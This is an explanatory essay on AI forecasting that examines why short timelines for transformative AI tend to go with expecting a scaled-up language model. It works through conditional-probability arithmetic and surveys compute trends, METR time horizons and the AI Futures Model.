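# How short AI timelines relate to the expectation that transformative AI will be a scaled-up language model

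## What is being forecast: a date and a kind of system

People who expect transformative AI within a few years usually also expect it to be a larger, further-trained version of today's language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People who think it will require a different kind of system usually give later dates.

People mention the association between short timelines and transformative AI that resembles a language model more often than they argue for it. In *Four visions of transformative AI success* (2024), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes described a camp whose members assume that transformative AI will "look, and act, and be trained, much like LLMs" (large language models). A commenter objected that one member of the camp gives this less than even odds, if it means that most of the system's abilities come from learning to predict text as today's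 models do. The commenter then assumed the association, adding that short timelines presumably do look more like that. Checking the association requires specifying what arrives on the forecast date and how close it has to be to a present-day language model.

### What arrives on the date

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level. Ideally it is a probability distribution, with some chance for each year and some for never, but people mostly quote only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. Two forecasters can share a median of 2035 and still disagree about whether the chance of arrival in the next three years is 5 percent or 25 percent.

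Forecasts also differ in the level of AI they refer to. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, traces this definition to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The review notes that forecasters often turn the definition into something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

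Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, but exact definitions vary. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of "most economically valuable work". A stricter definition requires a system to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another, based on psychometrics, compares the system with a well-educated adult across ten domains. GPT-5 scored 57 percent on this scale, with serious deficits in long-term memory. Superintelligence is a higher bar than any of these, requiring AI to be much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

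AGI and superintelligence describe what a system can do, while transformative AI describes its effects on the world, which may come years later. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. When American factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so electrification is a poor guide to how long AI's effects will take.

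Wording alone can move a forecast date by decades. The RAND review cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor," phrases that many readers would take for near-synonyms. The review defines the first phrase in one place as machines outperforming humans at every task, and in another as machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person. The 69-year gap between the two dates is about five times the 13 years by which the date for high-level machine intelligence moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a change that commentators treated as a large shift in expert opinion.

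### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large collection of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths. These strengths are numbers called parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. Almost all of today's models use a network design called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017.

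Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet and books. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more likely. Predicting well across all of that text requires the network to build complex internal representations of language. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage.

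The next stage is training on human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people prefer. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article on the news site Transformer, this mostly trains the model to present what it has already learned in an agreeable way.

After that comes reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error from rewards. Developers set it tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as programs that must pass tests or proofs that must be valid. The model gets a reward only when it succeeds, and training shifts its parameters toward whatever worked. Transformer credits this stage with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. It also notes that the main limitation is that many real situations have no clear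 right answer, or make it hard to tell which action deserved the reward.

Finally, users run the trained model as an agent, with a program around it that gives it tools. The model writes a command, such as one to run code or search a database, and the program executes it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model finishes the task or gives up. The loop ordinarily doesn't change the model's parameters, so whatever the agent finds out about a job stays in its notes and working text. The standard recipe lacks continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience during use, and much of the argument about whether the recipe is enough concerns that gap.

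### What "a scaled-up language model" can mean

Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, data or parameters with broadly the same method. "Broadly" leaves room for very different claims. In order of distance from the basic recipe, someone who expects transformative AI to be "a scaled-up language model" might mean:

1. the same recipe made bigger, with text prediction doing nearly all the work and human feedback as a finish;
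2. the recipe plus a great deal of reinforcement learning;
3. a language model inside a larger agent, with tools, stored notes and perhaps separate components for memory or planning;
4. a transformer trained on other data or with another aim, such as predicting video;
5. deep learning of some other kind, that is, a many-layered neural network with a different design;
6. something else, such as a system built partly on explicit rules, or a learning method closer to the brain's.

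Hardly anyone would call the last two a language model, but they are on the ladder because people who reject the other options turn to them. A forecaster's probability for "this far from the basic recipe, or less" cannot fall as we move down the ladder. To use made-up numbers, someone could consistently give 10 percent to the bigger recipe alone, 50 percent to everything up to a language model inside an agent, and 90 percent to everything up to deep learning of any kind. Asked whether transformative AI will be an LLM, this person could honestly answer "probably not" or "even odds", depending on how much of the ladder they count as an LLM.

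It is most useful to call a system LLM-like if its makers built it mainly by scaling and extending today's language models, including by adding reinforcement learning and using them as agents. A new paradigm differs in its basic learning method. Transformers trained on something other than language are a borderline case. In 2022, for instance, researchers trained a small GPT-type network only on lists of Othello moves and found that its internal activity came to represent the board. They were applying the language-model method to other data. A transformer that learned everything by trial and error, with no human text to imitate, would be a new paradigm even though its architecture is the same.

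Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that anyone who says AGI needs a new paradigm should specify where it would branch off from the development of current models. That development runs from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010 and the transformer in 2017 to chatbots in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, would branch off before language models but stay within deep learning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would depart further from current models and combine insights from deep learning with something else.

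Byrnes's *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) sorts candidate algorithms for transformative AI into six categories, A to F. Language models occupy A and B, and C is a broad class of systems near them. D and E are further away and differ in whether the system is a deep neural network (Byrnes holds that the brain's networks are not "deep" in the engineering sense). An "LLM plateau-ist", in his coinage, thinks that A and B, "and usually also (C)", will stall before reaching transformative levels. Plateau-ists can therefore disagree about most of the categories, and one may expect transformative AI to come from C, a short step from current models. Byrnes himself expects a more brain-like design, which he regards as a threat, not a goal. He gave low weight to A, B and C and considered E the most likely, and he suspected that he was the only full-time researcher on existential risk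 from AI who did.

In June 2026 Byrnes added a note regretting the word "plateau", since his claim is easy to misread as a prediction that progress will stop. He should have said that language models may keep getting better at some things while remaining bad at others that transformative AI requires. He gave the example of chess engines, which keep improving but will not transform the world, even though each version of the program Stockfish easily beats the one before. Rising scores on the things language models are good at do not refute this claim, so a forecaster who holds it has to say which abilities will stay missing before anyone can test it. Byrnes mostly declines to say, on the grounds that a correct answer might speed up dangerous research.

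Replies to the post divided up the meaning of "LLM" in another way. One commenter distinguished three positions: that the current setup made bigger will never reach AGI; that a transformer trained on language modelling never will, though a transformer with other data or objectives might; and that a language model built on the transformer never will, though a language model with some other architecture or training process might. The second position's alternative keeps the transformer, while the third's keeps language modelling, so the ladder simplifies a space with more than one dimension. Another reader more or less accepted all three positions but added, "that is not to say timelines are long", fearing that people already know most of what AGI requires.

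The boundary between extending a language model and replacing it is also unclear among people building AI systems. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), a later essay by Byrnes, a reader with a background in brain modelling agreed that current models lack some secret ingredient but expected AGI to be "extra stuff stapled to an LLM" rather than a new paradigm. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, told the publication Transformer that language models must be integrated with a symbolic procedure, one that manipulates explicit concepts, before they can invent truly new things. At this level of detail, both proposals add something to a language model, but the commenter counts his as a continuation of language models, while the article places Cao's start-up, Unreasonable Labs, among the alternatives to scaling. David Silver's company Ineffable Intelligence is a clearer case, because it aims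 to build systems that learn from experience and play without imitating human data, and such systems could not reasonably be called "LLM-like".

The meaning of "LLM" has also changed during the debate, so old statements for or against "LLMs" don't automatically apply to the systems called that today. In 2023 Byrnes wrote, in the discussion under his post, that language models had largely succeeded by giving up on reinforcement learning, apart from an optional step at the end. By 2026 reinforcement learning was a central part of how developers made them, and people on both sides of the debate normally counted it as part of what an LLM is. Anyone who said in 2023 that "LLMs" would fall short for lack of reinforcement learning now has to say whether the present kind counts. Byrnes can reply that it does not, because he meant the much more central role that reinforcement learning plays in the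 brain, and he still basically stands by the post.

### Two events that one phrase runs together

A forecast that language models will "get there" may mean that they will fully automate AI research, doing all or nearly all of the work of designing, training and testing better AI systems. Or it may mean that superintelligence itself will be a scaled-up language model.

If a scaled language model is superintelligent, then language models can automate AI research, because a superintelligence outdoes the best humans at intellectual tasks, including AI research. But language models that automate AI research need not become superintelligent themselves, because they could find a quite different design that does. A consistent forecaster must therefore consider research automation by language models at least as likely as a superintelligent language model, and may consider it much more likely. A reader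 of Byrnes's 2023 post took roughly this view, writing that language models will plateau, but not before they can help people create "LLMs++", some unspecified improvement, after which the process repeats.

The essay *On the future of language models* argues that language models, in their most straightforward form, naturally scale to around human level and no further, because they learn by emulating what humans produce. If so, they could be capable enough to automate research, while superintelligence would require some other method. The argument is strongest for models that are only scaled up, and much weaker for models also trained with reinforcement learning, because a checker can reward a valid proof even if no human could have written it.

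The distinction affects what a forecaster commits to by giving a date. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2030 because language models will have automated AI research by 2029 has made a definite claim about the tools AI companies will use in 2029, but not about the design of the systems those tools go on to build.

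## The probability argument that ties an early date to language models

A commenter under Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* objected that "the success of LLMs is the only reason people have super short timelines". The commenter added that anyone who doubts that language models will scale to AGI has no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years. This objection contains the whole argument for linking short timelines to language models, and stating it in probabilities makes its assumptions easier to see.

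Let L be the proposition that the first transformative AI is LLM-like, and N the proposition that it is not. P(L) is the probability a forecaster gives to L before assuming anything about the arrival date, and P(N) is 1 − P(L). F_L(t) is the probability that transformative AI arrives by date t if L is true, and F_N(t) is the corresponding probability if N is true. Because L implies that transformative AI arrives, F_L(t) must eventually reach 1. The simplest way to handle the possibility that it never arrives is to include it in N, which keeps F_N(t) below 1 for every t.

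### From the date to the system

Transformative AI can arrive by date t in two ways. Either L is true and it arrives in time, which has probability P(L)F_L(t), or N is true and it arrives in time, which has probability P(N)F_N(t). Adding these gives the total chance of arrival by t. The chance that the system is LLM-like, given that it arrives by t, is the LLM-like part of that total:

P(L | by t) = P(L)F_L(t) / (P(L)F_L(t) + P(N)F_N(t))

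The denominator is an average of F_L(t) and F_N(t), weighted by the forecaster's initial probabilities for L and N. If F_L(t) is larger than F_N(t), it is also larger than their average, so P(L | by t) is higher than P(L). If the two are equal, arrival by t leaves the probability of L unchanged, and if F_L(t) is smaller, arrival by t lowers it. The forecaster's initial probability for L affects the size of the change but not its direction, unless that probability is 0 or 1, in which case it doesn't change.

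The same rule is easier to use with odds. A probability of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1, and 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. If we suppose that transformative AI arrives by t, we multiply the odds on L by F_L(t)/F_N(t).

Take an invented example, with numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A forecaster is evenly split, so P(L) = 0.5. If L is true, the chance of arrival is 0.6 by the end of 2030 and 0.8 by the end of 2035. If N is true, it is 0.1 and 0.3. Out of 100 possible futures in these proportions, the forecaster expects the following:

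| When transformative AI arrives | LLM-like | Not LLM-like | LLM-like share |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| After 2035, or never | 10 | 35 | 22% |

So P(L | by 2030) is 30/35, or 0.86. For 2035, the forecaster adds the first two rows, which gives P(L | by 2035) as 40/55, or 0.73.

The probability that transformative AI will be a language model depends on whether we suppose it arrives by 2035 or in 2035. The forecaster's 0.73 is for arrival by 2035, and it is that high only because it includes arrivals up to 2030, most of which are language models. For arrival in the five years after 2030, the forecaster gives even odds. The two questions are easy to confuse because people tend to quote a single year for their timeline.

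### From the system to the date

The total chance of arrival by t also equals F_N(t) + P(L)(F_L(t) − F_N(t)). With P(L) at 0.5, the chance of arrival by 2030 is 0.35. If the forecaster raises P(L) to 0.8 because of a new result, and nothing else changes, the chance of arrival by 2030 rises to 0.50, and the chance by 2035 rises from 0.55 to 0.70.

Both chances rise by 15 points because the gap between F_L and F_N is 0.5 at both dates. The ratio, however, is 6 in 2030 and only about 2.7 in 2035. The ratio determines how strongly arrival by a given date suggests that the system is a language model, while the gap determines how much a change in P(L) changes the chance of arrival by that date. One can be large while the other is small. Suppose that for a much nearer date, F_L is 0.06 and F_N is 0.01. The ratio is still 6, so a system that arrived that soon would still very probably be a language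 model. But raising P(L) from 0.5 to 0.8 now adds only 1.5 points to the chance of arrival. A forecaster can therefore be nearly sure that transformative AI won't come next year, even if they are also nearly sure that it would be a language model if it did.

Forecasters who agree about F_L and F_N can still give very different dates if they disagree about P(L). Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, is skeptical of language models. In a comment on *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), by the blogger Zvi, he gave about 20 percent to the scenarios in which language models scale to a transformative technology or beyond. With P(L) at 0.2 and the invented values of F_L and F_N, the chance of arrival would be 20 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2035, so the median would fall after 2035. With P(L) at 0.8 and the same F_L and F_N, the median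 would be 2030.

Even that skeptic, if told that transformative AI will arrive by 2030, should think it 60 percent likely to be a language model. Byrnes is more skeptical. He wrote that language models will not scale to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", while allowing that he could be wrong. If that amounts to a P(L) of 5 percent, the example's ratio of 6 raises it to 24 percent, so he would still think another paradigm more likely if superintelligence came by 2030. His timeline therefore depends almost entirely on F_N. In 2025 he put the next paradigm "probably 5 to 25 years" away and did not rule out 2030.

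### What the formula takes as given

The values of F_L and F_N have to come from outside the formula. It would work equally well with the two columns of the example swapped, and an early date would then count against language models. People usually set F_L high because language models already exist and their progress can be extrapolated, and set F_N low because inventing and developing a new paradigm takes time. Either assumption could be wrong. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* disputes the one about F_N, granting that AGI needs a new paradigm but denying that it must therefore be far off. In the formula, a low P(L) leads to a late date only if F_N is also low, which needs a separate argument.

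The correlation between the two beliefs is not evidence for either of them. A survey might find that everyone with short timelines expects a language model and everyone with long timelines expects something else. This would happen if respondents agreed about F_L and F_N but disagreed about P(L), whether L or N was true. The correlation reflects how people combine their beliefs, which can be coherent even if they rest on a mistaken P(L).

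A participant in the dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* says his median time to superintelligence is decades after he talks with two of his acquaintances and single-digit years after he talks with two others. He may have good reasons each time, since the people he talks to have different arguments. But the shorter estimate adds no evidence beyond the arguments that produced it, so he could not use it as a further reason to expect superintelligence to come from language models.

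For the same reason, the 0.86 in the example cannot simply replace the 0.5. It is conditional on transformative AI arriving by 2030, but a forecaster who thinks such an arrival fairly likely has not seen it happen.

### The race version

Another way to set up the problem treats the two routes as competitors. Let h_L be the chance per year that an LLM-like system becomes the first transformative AI, given that none has arrived yet, and let h_N be the same chance for every other kind of system. Over a short period, such as a day, the chance that both arrive is negligible. The chance of some arrival is then proportional to h_L + h_N, and the LLM-like share of arrivals at that moment is

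h_L / (h_L + h_N)

In the example, transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2030 in 65 of the 100 futures. Over the next five years, it arrives as a language model in 10 of those 65 and as something else in another 10. If the rates are steady over those years, h_L and h_N are each about 3.7 percent a year, and the share is one half. Through 2030, there were six arrivals by the language-model route for every one by the other route.

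This version shows more clearly than the first formula that the date is evidence about the kind of system only if the ratio of h_L to h_N changes over time. If h_L were always twice h_N, even as both rose or fell, two-thirds of arrivals would be LLM-like in both 2028 and 2048. The date would then be uninformative, even for a forecaster who thought an early language-model arrival very likely. F_L and F_N would be equal at every date, because the arrival date would have the same distribution whichever kind of system came first.

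The association therefore holds only if language models' advantage over other routes shrinks as the years pass. A strong chance that they produce transformative AI soon is not enough. Their advantage could shrink because progress in language models slows down or because other approaches catch up. It could also shrink without any change in the technology, because the forecaster does not know whether language models can produce transformative AI at all. Each year in which they fail to do so makes it look less likely that they can, which lowers the forecaster's h_L.

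Raising h_N also brings the expected date forward, but it makes transformative AI less likely to be a language model. So the usual association between short timelines and expecting a language model will not hold for a person whose timelines are short because they expect a new paradigm soon.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Few people have published a number for P(L | by t). Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gave one in a June 2025 comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He estimated that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65 percent chance that language models "basically scaled to AGI" and were the key paradigm. (The comment is identifiable as his because it refers to *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025) as the commenter's own essay.)

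By AGI he meant the full automation of AI research. He also counted systems that start from a language model and then undergo reinforcement learning on agentic tasks, so his category is close to "LLM-like" as defined above. He gave about 30 percent for superintelligence "made basically by scaling LLMs" and said he felt even more confused about that. He said his view was not very well considered and might change substantially, although he found it hard to imagine the 65 percent figure going above 90 percent or below 30 percent.

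Greenblatt did not say whether the 30 percent also assumes AGI before 2035. If it does, the chance that language models go on to superintelligence, given that they automate AI research, is 30/65, or 46 percent, because superintelligent language models could also automate that research. On these numbers, Greenblatt would consider superintelligence slightly less likely than not to be a scaled-up language model, even if language models had automated AI research.

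For someone who starts evenly split, the 65 percent corresponds to odds of 65 to 35, so F_L/F_N for 2035 must be about 1.86. This means arrival before 2035 would be a little under twice as likely if language models are the way to AGI as it would be if they are not. The link is weaker than in the invented example, where the ratio for the same date is about 2.7. At the top of his range, 90 percent, the ratio is 9. At the bottom, 30 percent, it is 0.43, which would make an early AGI evidence *against* language models.

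These ratios depend on the even split, which is an assumption Greenblatt didn't state. If someone already gives L 65 percent before hearing a date, the same figure implies a ratio of 1, so the date is no evidence about the type of system. If they start at 20 percent, it implies a ratio of 7.4. Greenblatt's 65 percent shows he thinks an AGI before 2035 would more likely than not come from language models, but it doesn't by itself show he thinks an early date makes this more likely.

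The same comment thread contains an estimate close to F_N. A commenter, apparently Greenblatt again, gave about a 20 percent chance of AGI within a decade if the current wave of progress fizzles, depending on the kind of fizzle. If F_N is 0.20, a ratio of 1.86 would put F_L at 0.37 and, for an evenly split forecaster, the total chance of AGI before 2035 at 0.29. Nobody in the thread offered that total as a forecast. The total is also probably too low, because N does not require a fizzle. Language models could keep improving and attract more money and talent to AI, and a different kind of system that benefits from both could still reach AGI first.

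### What a missed deadline implies

If an early arrival favors language models, the lack of one must count against them. When date t passes without transformative AI, the odds on L are multiplied by (1 − F_L(t))/(1 − F_N(t)). In the example, P(L) falls from 0.5 to 0.31 if nothing has arrived by the end of 2030, and to 0.22 if nothing has by the end of 2035. At the end of 2035, the believer who started at 0.8 would be at 0.53, and the skeptic who started at 0.2 would be at 0.07. They would still disagree because the same evidence multiplies both their odds by the same factor.

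A lower P(L), like Byrnes's prediction of a plateau, is compatible with language models that keep getting better and more useful.

In a reply to Greenblatt's comment, the writer proposed moving Greenblatt's cut-off from 2035 to between 2030 and 2032. The writer is very probably the pseudonymous LessWrong user Noosphere89, because *All of Noosphere89's Comments + Replies* links to the same short post for the same point, that the tasks used to measure AI progress need unusually little long-term memory. The writer gives two reasons for the earlier date. Growth in computing power must slow around then, because AI companies will have used up the spare capacity of existing chip factories and will have to wait for new ones. Easily available text for pretraining will also run short, after which simple scaling would take two decades at best. The writer concludes that if language models have not fully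 automated AI research by then, that is a "huge update" towards needing a new paradigm.

Other analyses mostly support a slowdown, though not a sudden stop. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) argues that funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success, and that natural text will run out at about the same time. Repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would then take until about 2050. In an exchange with Noosphere89, Nesov put the financial limit at roughly $200 billion for a single training system, reached between 2027 and 2029.

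Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimated that AI chips took up about 15 percent of chip manufacturing capacity, which leaves room for that share to double fewer than three times. It also suggested that AI progress might not slow until two or three years after computing growth does. If computing growth slows in 2029, the effect on AI might not show until 2031 or 2032, which favors the later end of the reply's range.

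Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, describes a more gradual change in *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. It estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year to the time needed to build it. If the existing trend held, OpenAI's computing cluster would be worth a trillion dollars by about 2030, but the extra building time pushes that back by roughly five years. But this estimate covers a company's whole stock of computing power. The company could still give a growing share of that stock to its largest training run, and Epoch AI thinks training compute might keep growing fivefold a year.

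A slowdown of this kind makes 2030 to 2032 a reasonable time to check on language models, but it does not by itself justify a "huge update". If F_N is 0.1, a missed deadline lowers an evenly split forecaster's probability for language models to 10 percent only if F_L is 0.9. The forecaster must therefore believe that if language models ever lead to transformative AI, there is a 90 percent chance they will do so by the deadline. Slower growth in computing does not establish that, because it is also compatible with language models succeeding later. Nesov himself concludes that the remaining progress might take decades, not that it will never come.

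The reply's two reasons also differ in force, because in the race version the date is informative about the system only if the ratio of h_L to h_N changes. A shortage of text mainly hurts systems that learn by predicting text, so it lowers h_L and has little effect on h_N. A shortage of computing power may slow every approach. According to the same reply, computing power is likely to be a key driver of progress even under a new paradigm, with the first AGI needing a great deal of it before anyone makes the method efficient. If so, slower computing growth would lower h_N as well, and a missed deadline would be weaker evidence about which route will win. It would be stronger evidence against language models if Byrnes is right that the next paradigm could train a human-level system on something like one gaming GPU, since researchers working on it would hardly notice the shortage.

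A missed deadline could also change h_N directly, by changing what AI companies do next. The participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* whose date moves with his company took OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as a sign that leading companies are willing to try new methods when returns diminish. If they moved researchers and computing power to new approaches after a disappointing 2030, h_N would rise as confidence in language models fell, and the expected date might slip by less than the miss suggests. If investors instead took the miss as proof that AGI was hype, they would pull money from the alternatives too, and transformative AI of either kind would probably come later.

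## From architecture to date: what can be extrapolated

Someone who expects transformative AI to be a language model can extrapolate from existing measurements, such as how fast training compute grows and how long a task the models can finish. No such measurements exist for a system that nobody has invented. The commenter who called the success of language models "the only reason" for very short timelines was referring to this difference. F_L can be estimated from measured trends, but F_N has to come from history or guesswork.

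Expecting transformative AI to be a scaled-up language model leads to early forecasts because language model trends are steep and current models already do part of the work in question. A slow trend would support a late date equally well. Forecasting methods also differ in how much they depend on the architecture, and the oldest depends on it least.

### The brain as a yardstick

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second a brain performs and forecast human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg (later a founder of DeepMind) used similar reasoning to forecast it for the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes this approach's track record as surprisingly good in its review of earlier methods.

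Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report for Open Philanthropy shifted the question from how much computing power it takes to run a brain to how much it takes to train a comparable system. Cotra estimated that amount, allowed for better algorithms that would reduce it, and projected when it would be available. Her median was around 2050, with substantial probability in the 2030s and 2040s. The estimate was uncertain because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, figures for the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in the biological assumptions can move the date by decades.

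Later revisions moved the date earlier, mainly because computing power and algorithms improved faster than the early models assumed. Tom Davidson's 2023 extension added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. It gave 2040 with his original settings and gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data.

This method does not require a language model, so someone who rejects language models as a route to AGI can use it too. It assumes that once the computing power exists, some learning method will turn it into general intelligence, which nobody has demonstrated. If the lack of cheap computing is what has held AGI back, F_L and F_N both rise, and an early date is weaker evidence about the kind of system.

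### Scaling laws and training compute

Scaling laws are specific to an architecture. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, its error at predicting text, falls as a power law when developers add compute, data or parameters. The loss is proportional to C^(−b), where C is compute, so each doubling of compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−b). If b were 0.05, each doubling would cut the loss by about 3.4 percent.

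The second trend is the growth of training compute, C, which has increased four- to sixfold a year for leading models since 2010. Combining the two trends gives a forecast of loss, but the relation between loss and general intelligence is unclear, so forecasters also use test scores, which have risen quickly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the best score rose from about 44 percent in 2020 to over 86 percent in 2024.

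This extrapolation relies in two places on the assumption that the current architecture will continue. First, researchers fitted the scaling curves to transformers that predict text. A different learning method could have a steeper curve, a flatter one or a worse starting point, and finding out would require building it and training it at several sizes. Second, the inference from falling loss to rising ability is also based on past results from language models.

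Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* divides the compute argument into two claims. The first is that compute will remain the main driver of progress in language models until transformative AI arrives, and the second is that compute will grow fast enough to allow a sufficiently large training run by 2035. The first claim fails if data or algorithms become the bottleneck. One reason the report gives for worrying about algorithms is that language models had historically done badly on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, though by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent on the second version of that test. The second claim fails if money, power or chips run short, or if the amount of compute needed is out of reach.

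The same report describes seven ways transformative AI could still arrive by 2035. In one, scaling works. In another, scaling stalls, but AI products earn enough to buy more computing power and restart it. In two more, scaling stalls for good, but AI systems take over AI research and either maintain the current pace or accelerate it. A fifth combines successful scaling with automated research, and the last two rely on a new approach to AI. The report argues that so many routes should raise our confidence in short timelines.

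I'd put little weight on the count.

Anyone can split a scenario into several, so what matters is their combined probability, which the report does not estimate. It also does not single out any scenario as especially likely. The list is more useful for showing that two of the seven routes to an early date do not need language models to succeed.

Compute figures have also become a poorer guide to progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo stressed that they were very unsure, but their best guess was that no company had yet done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. If they were right, AI progressed quickly for a year without a much larger training run, which is a reason to measure what models can do instead of how much compute was used to train them.

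### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed a measure called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent.

To measure a model's time horizon, METR first has people with relevant expertise do a set of software and research tasks. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid them extra for speed or success, and an attempt failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that two people complete in one hour and four hours counts as a two-hour task. Models then attempt the same tasks with no time limit.

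Models nearly always succeed at the shortest tasks and mostly fail at the longest. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, which we can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where t is the human time for the task and s sets how sharply success falls off. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon is always shorter. If s is 1, for example, it is a quarter of h. A horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours, since it may finish in minutes.

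GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) had one of about 50 minutes. Over that period the horizon doubled roughly every seven months. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and found that models' time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Part of the change from earlier estimates came from the new tasks, which steepened the trend by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

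In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, so the test was running out of hard tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue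 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The growth rate in METR's time horizon trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

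Equal steps on the chart also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models moved through that easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration but cannot explain the growth from one hour to twelve.

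Every system on this trend line is a language model, although the test would work for any AI that can use a computer. The line runs from GPT-2, which only predicted text, to agents trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning. Extending it therefore assumes that developers will keep finding improvements of similar size, whether or not the training method changes. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the recent fast growth came from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, and that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute.

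### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI companies fully automate coding in early 2027 and reach superintelligence within about a year. The group has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs," which Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites to show how much weight people put on the test. The AI Futures Model uses the METR trend to estimate a date for the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

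The model's inputs are the company's computing power and its research staff, both of which grow more slowly in later years as money, chips and recruits run short. The model converts these into research progress, adds the contribution of AI systems that already help with the research, and allows for ideas getting harder to find. Research makes the software more efficient, and effective compute is that efficiency multiplied by training compute. For example, if a company uses ten times the training compute and its new algorithms need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute has grown 30-fold.

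The time horizon then grows with effective compute rather than calendar time. Eli Lifland, one of the modelers, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that extrapolating over calendar time would miss both a slowdown in investment and a speed-up from automated research. The modelers choose the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the model calculates how much effective compute that takes and when the company will have it. The model's later stages cover progress from there to superintelligence, driven mostly by "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Running the model many times with different settings gives a distribution of dates.

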